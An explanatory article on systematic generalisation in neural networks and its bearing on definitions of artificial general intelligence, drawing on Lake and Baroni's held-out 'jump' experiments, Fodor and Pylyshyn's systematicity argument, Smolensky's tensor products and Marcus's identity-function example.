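# Systematic generalisation and the debate over artificial general intelligence

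## What are systematic generalisation and AGI?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, whether those parts are words or something else. *Compositional-ARC*, by Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, tests it with shapes on a grid. A system that can shift a figure and can rotate one should be able to do both to the same figure without examples of the two combined. Several researchers hold that human-like reasoning depends on this ability and that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, lack it. If they are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person, may be further off than rising test scores suggest. Others expect bigger networks and more training to produce the ability without any new idea. Researchers also use both terms in more than one sense, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

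For example, a toy language might have four verbs, each of which can be used alone, with "twice" or with "thrice", making twelve commands. The meaning of a command is the series of actions it calls for. A learner is trained on ten of the commands and their meanings. The other two, "jump twice" and "jump thrice", are called held-out combinations because the learner has seen "jump", "twice" and "thrice" in training, but never "jump" with either of the other two words.

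| Verb | Bare | With "twice" | With "thrice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | WALK WALK | WALK WALK WALK |
| run | RUN | RUN RUN | RUN RUN RUN |
| look | LOOK | LOOK LOOK | LOOK LOOK LOOK |
| jump | JUMP | held out | held out |

A learner that has found the rule replies JUMP JUMP to "jump twice" and JUMP JUMP JUMP to "jump thrice". This toy example is based on the much larger set of commands in Lake and Baroni (2018). *Generalization without Systematicity*, as the paper is titled, gives the rule for "twice" as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). Any verb can replace x, so once the learner knows what "jump" means on its own, it can work out "jump twice" with no further training.

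A memoriser has ten entries, and neither command is among them. A strict memoriser therefore gives no answer. A looser one uses the stored command that seems closest, so it might reply JUMP (from "jump") or WALK WALK (from "walk twice"), each of which is half right. Lake and Baroni looked for the closest training commands inside one of their trained networks. The closest to "run twice" was "look twice", with a similarity of 0.72 out of a maximum of 1, while the closest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at only 0.19.

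The ten examples do not prove the rule-learner right, because they would equally fit a language in which "twice" means three times when it follows "jump". Real languages do have exceptions of this sort, and children who have learned the English past-tense rule get them wrong when they say "goed" or "breaked". The rule-learner therefore relies on a preference for uniform rules, which happens to give the right answer in the toy language. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They suspect that a network that gets "jump twice" wrong has generalised in a way people would not, but it has not made a logical error.

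### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

A language is compositional if the meaning of each expression is determined by its parts and how they are combined. The toy language is fully compositional, while English is only mostly so, because the meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket" can't be worked out from its words. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out that this principle doesn't constrain a language unless one also specifies what counts as a part and what counts as a way of combining parts. For example, a dictionary that treats each of the twelve commands as one indivisible part does not violate the principle.

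The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term "systematicity" in 1988, in a paper arguing against neural networks as models of thought. They used it for a property of minds, that having one ability comes with having related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Hupkes and colleagues repeat a classic example with adjectives, that a person who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with a mind that stores whole sentences, as in a dictionary, and cannot understand a sentence it has not stored.

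Hupkes and colleagues also argue that any model that gets something right outside its training must have some parts and some way of recombining them, so in a weak sense it is already systematic. This makes it harder to settle whether a model is systematic, and they think it more useful to ask whether its parts and rules are the ones that govern the language.

Productivity concerns length. A speaker with a finite vocabulary can, in principle, keep building longer sentences forever. Suppose the toy language gains the word "and". A learner trained only on chains of two commands ("walk twice and look") is productive if it can carry out a chain of seven. No experiment can show that a person's language is unbounded, because lives and memories are finite, which is why Hupkes and colleagues call productivity the more controversial of the two notions. They test it separately, by training a model on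 short sequences and testing it on longer ones. A model may handle new combinations but fail on longer sequences, or the reverse.

### How new is a new combination?

All machine learning aims at right answers on examples outside the training data, so novelty alone does not distinguish systematic generalisation from ordinary generalisation. Lake and Baroni's experiments show the difference. Their full language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, with modifiers such as "around left" and with "and" and "after" to join commands. In one experiment they trained networks on a random four-fifths of the commands and tested them on the rest. The test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new to the networks, but each half had occurred 83 times in training as part of other commands. Even when Lake and Baroni trained on only 2% of the commands, every test command without "and"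 or "after" also appeared in the training set an average of eight times, either alone or within a longer command.

Ordinary generalisation is getting right answers on new examples that resemble the training examples in every way that matters. It depends on coverage, the share of possible combinations that the training examples include. With good coverage, a learner can get many new examples right by joining large remembered pieces.

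In another test, Lake and Baroni removed a whole class of combinations from the training data. They trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, repeated many times, and on the other verbs in all their uses. They then tested the networks on commands that combined "jump" with every modifier and conjunction. These commands were out of distribution, meaning that they differed from the training examples in a specified way. Networks that had performed almost perfectly on the random test failed almost completely on this one.

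The missing commands in both tests are strictly new combinations of known parts, so the tests differ in degree. Robert Hadley proposed a way to grade such differences in 1994. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle familiar words in new combinations as long as each word is in a position where it appeared in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle a word in a position that the word never occupied in training. Hadley placed between these levels learners that can handle embedded clauses but still need to have seen each word in the matching position of a simple sentence. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply the grading to well-known tests and suspect that the random test requires only weak systematicity. The jump test is meant to require strong systematicity, which Hadley thought closest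 to what people do. People who disagree about whether networks can generalise systematically are often using different standards, one side the weak and the other the strong.

### Right answers and what lies behind them

Suppose two systems both reply JUMP JUMP. One uses a rule with a slot for the verb, and the other uses a table to which someone has added the two missing entries. They behave the same on these commands but would differ on a fifth verb. A system has behavioural systematicity if it gives right answers on new combinations, and structural systematicity if it has internal parts and rules that guarantee those answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about structure. Vegner and colleagues, who say "representational" instead of "structural", complain that most later tests measure behaviour even though the tests' designers claim to be answering Fodor and Pylyshyn.

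Psychologists who study animals have found that passing a test does not always show the ability it was meant to measure. In one standard task, an animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and must choose the other pair that shows the same relation, such as two blue shapes rather than one red and one blue. Some animals passed, and researchers concluded that they understood "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that certain animals were only responding to how much variety a set of items contained. A test can also miss an ability that is present. A young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but fail the test out of boredom, and a network may contain a usable rule that another component keeps from reaching the output. Vegner and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need support from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally.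 This is a demanding standard, and behaviour may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a system will get right, provided that the test covers the cases that will come up.

### The machines

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train it, researchers give it an input, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Lake and Baroni did this 100,000 times for each network. Nobody writes a rule for "twice" into the weights, so if the network contains anything like that rule, training produced it.

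Most current language systems use a type of network called a transformer. A transformer processes all the words in a sentence together, while older language networks processed them one at a time. For each word, a mechanism called attention calculates how much the other words should count in that word's representation.

A large language model is a very big transformer trained on text. During pretraining, the long first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this task is special because predicting words well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

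After pretraining, reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of text to imitate. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code. A person, another model or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts similar to those that scored well.

A model can also learn from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it, and continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, built a transformer to do this with invented words. It trained on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, and then had to solve a new task from a handful of examples with its weights frozen. Training on many small tasks so that a model can learn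 a new one from only a few examples is called meta-learning.

People who expect scale alone to be enough would keep the same kind of network and training but add parameters, data and computation. The usual alternative is a neurosymbolic system, which joins a network to explicit symbols, rules or programs. Current products fall between the two. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer (a chain of thought), and the software around a model, called its harness, supplies context, stores the model's notes and runs its tools, some of which are ordinary programs.

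Pretraining also makes the toy test unreliable. Training data drawn from much of the web almost certainly includes "jump twice", and outsiders cannot check which combinations it leaves out. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers have trained themselves. Invented words solve only part of the problem, because the training data may still contain the pattern.

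### Rival definitions of AGI

Some definitions of AGI are based on breadth of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper scores machines on ten abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the total score.

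OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, goes by work. Its charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that definitions differ mainly in whether they require a machine to be able to do tasks or to be able to learn to do them. They would drop the word "general" because, they argue, people are not general either. They say that humans are bad at chess as a species, and that Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

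Whether an AGI must generalise systematically depends largely on which of these definitions is used. Chollet's comes closest to requiring it, and the toy language shows why. With v verbs and m modifiers there are v × (m + 1) commands. A rule-learner needs to see each verb once on its own and each modifier once with some verb, which is v + m examples, while a memoriser needs to see every command. For the toy language that is 6 examples against 12. For 1,000 verbs and 50 modifiers it is 1,050 against 51,000, and if modifiers can be stacked, the number the memoriser needs grows exponentially. A learner that cannot recombine what it knows will therefore score badly on efficiency in almost any task. Chollet's definition requires more than recombination, however, because a new task may involve parts that the learner has never met.

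The breadth definition includes the requirement for systematic generalisation in one of its ten abilities, "on-the-spot reasoning". Hendrycks and colleagues describe this ability as solving novel problems without relying exclusively on learned habits and schemas. It includes inducing a rule from cases and adapting to feedback. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a system that could not do these things would fail. But the description does not mention held-out combinations, and a test-taker that had already seen a very wide range of problems might find few of the test problems novel.

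OpenAI's definition does not require systematic generalisation. If training covered most paid work densely enough, a system could qualify as AGI by combining pieces it had memorised. The definition leaves open whether any training could cover paid work that densely, which is an empirical question about jobs and data.

The choice of definition can determine whether a given machine counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and could not be settled under the economic definition without data on machines replacing labour. One person did the scoring, and the evidence predates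 the 2026 models, but the difference in results does not depend on fine judgements.

The definition of AGI also matters in practice. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, tied the announcement to the wording in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work. Brockman was less precise when asked whether this was a formal declaration, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another reporter cited by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

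Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI had arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, disagreed. He said a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and would learn much better than people do from far less reading. His objection is to how inefficiently the models learn, so showing that Astra can perform more tasks would not address it.

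## Why would general intelligence require systematic generalisation?

People who say that AGI requires systematic generalisation could mean several things. The behavioural claim is that any machine as broadly capable as a person would have to handle new combinations correctly. The structural claim is that such a machine would need internal symbols that stay the same from one thought to the next, and rules that act on how those symbols are arranged. The deficit claim is that today's neural networks lack the behaviour, the structure or both. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

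The main arguments support different claims. Counting the possible combinations supports the behavioural claim. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for the structural claim, but about human minds rather than machines. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for the deficit claim about the networks of his day.

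### Too many combinations to learn one by one

Suppose a description has ten slots, and each slot can take any of the same 20 fillers. There are 20^10 possible descriptions, or about 10^13. A learner that studied a thousand of them every second would need about 325 years to see them all. A fast computer could finish sooner, but no training set covers a space that grows 20-fold with each extra slot. With 20 slots, there are about 10^26 possible descriptions.

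With 10 slots and 20 fillers, a rule that gives each filler in each slot its own contribution needs only 10 × 20 = 200 slot-filler pairs. Each example shows ten pairs, so twenty examples can cover them all if the first example has the first filler in every slot, the second has the second filler in every slot, and so on.

The saving depends on the slots being independent. If they interact in pairs, the learner has 18,000 facts to find (45 pairs of slots, with 400 ways to fill each). If they interact in threes, it has 960,000. If every slot affects every other, there is no shortcut. The argument therefore applies to the parts of the world that can be divided into fairly independent pieces. Language and arithmetic mostly can, and so can much practical work.

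Counting shows that a broadly capable machine can't rely on memorisation alone. It doesn't show that the machine must get every combination right, because most of the 10^13 descriptions may never come up, and those that do may resemble the training examples closely enough for ordinary generalisation. It also doesn't show that the machine needs symbols, because any system that treats the slots more or less separately avoids having to memorise every combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a related point about theories of the mind. They argue that a theory should not explain an ability as a stored list of inputs and outputs, even for a finite task, if the list would make unreasonable demands on memory.

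### Few examples and changing conditions

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman base the case on how much experience a learner needs. One of their examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known game-playing network from 2015 had about 924 hours of experience with the game, but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had about two. Later versions scored far better, but also after very long training.

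Lake and his colleagues then ask what happens when the goal changes. A person who knows Frostbite can use the same knowledge of floes, igloos and points to try for the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, without learning the game again. They think this is possible because people build new ideas out of old ones, understand what causes what, and have learned how to learn. Compositionality is thus one of several ingredients in a machine that learns as people do. A company that can run 924 hours of simulated play for every game may not need such a machine, unless it faces a new task it cannot simulate.

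Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, focus more on conditions that change after training. They borrow the psychologist's distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and suggest that networks have been much better at the fast kind. A driver who can rely on habit on a familiar road has to think in a country where traffic keeps to the other side, combining the unfamiliar rule with everything they know about driving that still applies.

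Goyal and Bengio hypothesise that a change in the world usually affects only a few things, if it is described at the right level. Switching off a lamp changes nearly every pixel in a camera's picture of a room, but it changes only one fact about the room. A learner whose knowledge comes in separate pieces would have to revise only one piece. Goyal and Bengio want to build preferences for this sort of knowledge into neural networks, so they accept something close to the behavioural claim without concluding that AI should go back to hand-written symbols.

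### The argument for symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about psychology. Some researchers at the time hoped that neural networks, which they called "connectionist" models, would replace the older picture of the mind as a device that manipulates symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against that hope roughly as follows.

1. Minds represent things. (Connectionists agreed.)
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
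3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it and not merely allow for it.
4. Symbolic systems explain it. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
5. Networks do not explain it, because their nodes have causes and effects but no parts that mean anything.
6. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a network.

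In support of the second premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that someone who had memorised a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn think animals don't either, and would bet that no creature can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the one in which the triangle is larger. They chose systematicity because it is a more modest premise than productivity, which an older argument had relied on and connectionists could deny.

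For the fourth and fifth premises, they describe two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the network, one node is labelled "A and B", another is labelled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains A, and the same rule handles "C and D" or anything else of that form. The network's "A and B" node has no such parts. Its label does, but the label is there for human readers, and the network would run the same way with different labels or none. Spreading the node over many units doesn't help, in their view, unless those units stand for parts of the thought.

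Such a network could therefore have any pattern of gaps. It might draw the inference from statements with three or five parts but not from those with two or four. A designer could avoid the gaps by always adding a node for "the girl loves John" alongside the one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates systematicity without explaining what enforces it in nature, and that symbolic structure is the only known mechanism that would.

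They do not object to networks as an account of how the brain runs a symbolic system, in the way that circuits run a program. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic system is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

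The second half of the dilemma matters more for psychology than for engineering. A psychologist wants to know which theory of the mind is right, so a network that merely implements a symbolic system counts as a defeat for connectionism. Someone building AGI would welcome such a network, particularly if it had learned to do this without help. The brain is a network of neurons, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that it produces systematic thought, so their argument can't be used to show that networks are incapable of it.

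Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, state that the 1988 argument was about explanation. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour and is probably the most efficient method for so small a language. But if every such mind has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why no mind has only three. The symbolic analysis explains this, because any system with a, b, R and a rule for joining them can form all four.

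Even this holds only "by default", as Goodale and Mascarenhas put it. A symbolic system whose rule allows *a* only in the first position will have gaps like a network's. Their answer is that the restricted rule is more complicated and would need some special motive. That is reasonable, but it replaces a guarantee with a preference for simple rules, which a network might also have.

The argument therefore gives less support to the structural claim about AGI than to the one about people. A theory of human minds has to explain why all of them are systematic, whereas a single machine only has to be systematic itself, for whatever reason. Structure would still be useful in a machine, because a general rule for joining a, b and R would give its owner grounds for trusting it on sentences that nobody has tested.

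### Can a network have parts and roles?

The best-known reply to the dilemma uses a method from Paul Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988). He treats a structure as a set of roles, such as the one who sees and the one who is seen, with a filler in each role. The network represents every role and every filler as a list of numbers. It joins a filler to a role by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other, an operation called a tensor product. It then adds up the results to represent the whole structure.

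For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). Let the agent, the one who sees, be (1, 1), and the patient, the one who is seen, be (1, −1). John as agent is then (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). The example leaves out the verb because it would need its own role and longer lists.

| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John saw Mary | John: (1, 1, 2, 2) | Mary: (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
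| Mary saw John | Mary: (3, 3, 1, 1) | John: (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

If the network just added John to Mary, it would get (4, 3) for both sentences, which doesn't show who saw whom. The sums in the table differ, and the network can recover the fillers from them. To find the agent of the first sentence, it splits the sum into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplies each pair by the agent's numbers, (1, 1), and adds the products within each pair. This gives 2 and 4. It then divides both by 2, which is the agent's numbers multiplied by themselves and added (1 × 1 + 1 × 1), to get (1, 2), or John. The same steps with the patient's numbers, (1, −1), give 6 and 2, which after division is (3, 1), or Mary.

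The same four units represent both sentences, and no single unit stands for John. Recovery is exact as long as the role patterns are linearly independent (no role's list is a sum of multiples of the others). With two numbers per role, only two roles can meet this condition, and adding more makes them gradually harder to tell apart. Smolensky regards this gradual decline as an advantage over a memory with a fixed number of boxes. He also contrasts his method with the simplest way to represent a sequence, which uses one unit for every element in every position. For the ten slots and 20 fillers above, that is 200 units, and turning on ten of them can represent any of the 10^13 descriptions. Even a crude network can therefore represent the whole space, but this doesn't show whether it can learn the right response to every description.

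Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts in a tensor product are not really there. A written sentence that contains "John" has the word on the page, where a process can act on it. The list (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain (1, 2), although one can calculate (1, 2) from it. They concluded that John, as a part of the whole, could not cause the network's behaviour. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini defends Smolensky's method, arguing that it explains systematicity without implementing a symbolic system.

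The philosophical dispute is about what counts as a part, but for AGI it seems enough that the network can reliably recover the filler and use it. There is some evidence that the method also helps with behaviour. Phillips and Halford compared people with simulated networks and found that tensor networks generalised to the same degree as people, while two widely used kinds of network did not. But the designer of a tensor network has built in the separation of roles from fillers. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky himself accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to get systematicity from a network, while a symbolic system provides it with almost no extra work. Smolensky's reply weakens the claim that AGI needs explicit symbols, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would produce anything equivalent.

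### How systematic is thought?

Kent Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubts that human thought is systematic, which both sides so far have assumed. He starts with language, where the natural definition of systematicity is that replacing a word with another of the same kind keeps a sentence grammatical. English breaks this rule constantly. Replacing "put" with "stowed" makes "John put his gear down" ungrammatical, and the reverse replacement does the same to "John stowed his gear". Likewise, "The basket is full" is a complete sentence, but "John is fond" needs a phrase saying what he is fond of.

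Johnson thinks that assigning "put" and "stow" to different kinds would save the definition only by making it trivial, because if any difference in behaviour puts two words in different kinds, every language is systematic by definition. He adds that linguists do not need such narrow kinds. "Boil" and "cook" can both take the food as their subject ("the meat boiled", "the meat cooked"), and "eat" and "cook" can both be used without naming the food ("Mary ate", "Mary cooked"). Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, both of which include "cook". A separate third kind for verbs like "cook" would explain nothing further.

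He argues that the case for systematic thought relies mostly on the arguments for systematic language, so it is no stronger. Intuition doesn't settle the question either. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box. The only truly systematic complex systems he knows of are the languages of logic and mathematics, which people designed to be systematic.

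These examples weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument less than they seem to. Johnson deliberately asks which sentences are grammatical, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking which ones a person can understand. "John put his gear" is ungrammatical, but English speakers can still understand it. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed for idioms, and said it was uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. Johnson suspects there is some truth in their remark that nobody's linguistic ability consists of understanding 67 unrelated sentences. But he does show that "systematic" means little until someone specifies which items should be interchangeable.

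This complicates tests of machines. If a network accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John", Johnson points out that one can always describe it as having learned a perfectly systematic language in which the two names belong to different kinds. The designer of an artificial language can avoid this problem by fixing the categories in advance, but in real tasks nobody supplies them. A generally intelligent system would have to learn which swaps work, because a system that swapped everything freely would also make mistakes.

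Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, disputes a different step in the argument, the inference that systematic thought must have a language-like format. If she is right, even a fully systematic mind need not contain anything like sentences.

### Outside the training examples

Marcus takes up the deficit claim by criticising models that aimed to do without any rules, for instance by learning the English past tense from examples of verbs. He says people extend general relationships to anything. For example, someone who hears a new name, "Dweezil", as the subject of one sentence can immediately use it as the object of another.

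His clearest example comes from "Relations between Variables", a chapter of Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2003). The reader sees four strings of digits with their outputs and then has to supply the output for a fifth string.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

The people he asked answered 1111. They had picked up the identity function, f(x) = x, in which the output is the same as the input. But the last digit of every training output is 0, so 1110 fits the examples just as well. The 1998 paper has the same puzzle in ordinary numbers. If 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8, then 7 might give 7, or it might give 6 under the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd ones". (Read as binary, the four training strings are the even numbers 10, 4, 14 and 0, and 1110 is one less than 1111.)

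A simple network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit tends to give 1110 because of how it is trained. The usual method changes each connection by an amount proportional to the activity at its start multiplied by the error at its end. The last input unit is 0 in every example, so its connections keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also always 0, so that unit learns to stay off whatever the other digits are. The other three output units learn to copy, but each output unit has its own incoming connections, so training those three does not change the connections into the fourth.

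Marcus calls the region that the training examples cover the training space. In his 1998 paper, he argues that two standard kinds of network cannot learn to extend a universal rule outside it. He limits this claim to learning, because weights that copy all four digits exist and a programmer could set them by hand. He thinks a network could also escape the limit if its architecture implemented operations on variables.

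A new combination can still be inside the training space. The string 1100 is not in the table, but each of its 1s is in a position where a 1 appeared in training, so by this standard it is inside. Difficulty arises when a familiar item appears in a position it has never occupied, like the final 1 in 1111 or Dweezil as an object. This distinction is close to Hadley's between weak and strong systematicity, and it means that Marcus's argument covers only the harder kind of new combination.

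The result also depends on how the network encodes its input. Marcus points out that if a single input unit represents the entire number by its level of activity, training sets the network's one weight to 1, and the network then copies 15 as readily as 14. But it can learn almost nothing else, and could never learn to match people in a phone book to their numbers, for example. In his view, the network's one connection is itself a rule, so the network has not done away with rules.

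Modern transformers complicate the argument further because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. What a transformer learns about the digit 1 in one position is at least available in the others, so the mechanism that produces 1110 doesn't directly apply to them. A symbol that never occurred in training would still be a problem. Every network probably extends some patterns and not others, depending on its design, and one has to test it to find out which.

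Marcus's premise about people has experimental support. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of nonsense syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then played them entirely new syllables. The infants attended longer when the new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they kept it ("wo fe wo"), which suggests that the infants had learned the pattern separately from the sounds. But Marcus also describes an experiment in which people learned as locally as his networks do. Experimenters secretly altered the feedback that people got when pointing at one or two places with a computer mouse. People corrected their aim at those places, but the correction faded quickly with distance.

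Researchers still dispute whether present networks have the deficit. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) has the subtitle "Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also finds a gap between networks and people, but one that is "smaller than ever before".

### Is it a precondition?

Systematicity is not sufficient for general intelligence. An eight-digit pocket calculator can add about 10^16 different pairs of numbers, almost none of which anyone has ever typed into it. It is fully systematic in behaviour and in structure, but it is not intelligent, because it cannot work out which sum would answer a question or recognise that a question isn't about sums. Calling systematicity a precondition for general intelligence means claiming that it is necessary, and this could be true in two ways.

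General intelligence could require systematic generalisation by definition. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that to think that a is F, one must be able to think that other things are F and that a has other properties. *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that philosophers have since used this principle for several different purposes, and that failing to specify which version an argument relies on causes problems. One could likewise define "intelligence" to include the ability to recombine concepts, and a definition of AGI based on learning new skills partly does this.

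But a definition settles very little. Johnson points out that if nothing counts as a thought unless it can recombine, the question "is thought systematic?" simply becomes "do people have thoughts?" Similarly, a machine that did most paid work by drawing on an enormous stock of examples might fail the definition of AGI but would still do the work. Anyone interested in what the machine could do would have to rephrase the question.

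The requirement is more useful when read as an empirical claim that, in a world like this one, nothing could be as broadly capable as a person without handling new combinations. The counting argument makes this plausible. People regularly face new situations made of familiar parts, such as a tax rule that changed last month applied to an unusual business. It is hard to see how training data could cover all such situations in advance, since people also create new ones. The structural claim has much weaker support when applied to all possible machines. It rests mostly on the lack of known alternatives, and the mechanisms known in 1988 are a poor guide to what training can produce.

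If the requirement is empirical, it can also be a matter of degree, and approximate systematicity may be enough. People are only approximately systematic, so a standard of perfect systematicity would exclude human intelligence, the one general intelligence that everybody agrees exists. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* cites studies in which people use shortcuts that depart from strict rules, and in which networks trained on many small tasks match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

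How approximate systematic generalisation can be depends on the task. If errors are independent, a system that gets each new combination right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90% of the time, it would need to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. Checking the work greatly reduces this problem if the errors are scattered. If they all fall on one kind of combination, as they did with "jump" in Lake and Baroni's networks, a second attempt is likely to produce the same wrong answer, and the average score can still be high despite this weakness.

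## Are people systematic, and has a neural network matched them?

For decades, claims about how systematic people are rested mostly on thought experiments like the one about Granny's cat. These can mislead, because anyone asked what "photobomb twice" means already knows English. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) measured the ability by teaching people an invented language. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a neural network had done as well as those people. Two groups have since tested the same kind of network on new questions and found large gaps.

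### Learning an invented language

The language has seven nonsense words. Four stand for colours, and three stand for rules that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The experimenters assigned words to meanings at random for each participant, so the table shows one possible version. It gives the rules English nicknames.

| Word | Meaning | Study examples |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | each word alone |
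| fep ("thrice") | give the preceding colour three times | dax fep = RED RED RED |
| blicket ("surround") | put the first colour on both sides of the second | wif blicket dax = GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki ("after") | give what follows it, then what precedes it | dax kiki lug = BLUE RED |
| rules combined | "kiki" applies last | wif blicket dax kiki lug = BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

Participants never saw the middle column. They studied 14 examples: the four colour words, two examples of each rule and four combinations. They then answered ten new items by arranging coloured circles. "Zup" appeared only alone in the study examples but occurred in every test item. Lake and Baroni's earlier test of networks used "jump" in the same way.

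One of the hardest items was equivalent to "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". "Kiki" applies last, so it divides the string into "zup blicket wif" and "dax fep". The first part gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW and the second gives RED RED RED. "Kiki" then puts the second part first, giving RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The instruction has six words and the answer has six colours, while the longest study example had five words and four colours.

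Lake and colleagues recruited 30 people online and kept the 25 who passed attention checks. They also dropped a participant's answers from any stage whose study examples that person had failed to reproduce. An answer counted as correct only if every circle was right. People got 80.7% of items right overall, 76.0% of those that combined rules and 72.5% of the six-colour ones. Without these exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time, never averaged more than 2.5% after training on the same 14 examples.

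People can therefore learn a rule from two examples and apply it to a word they have never seen it used with, though they got about one answer in five wrong. Many of the errors had a pattern. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one colour for each word, as if the words for rules also named colours. In 23.3% of the errors on items with "kiki", the participant joined the two parts without swapping them, which in the example above would give YELLOW GREEN YELLOW RED RED RED.

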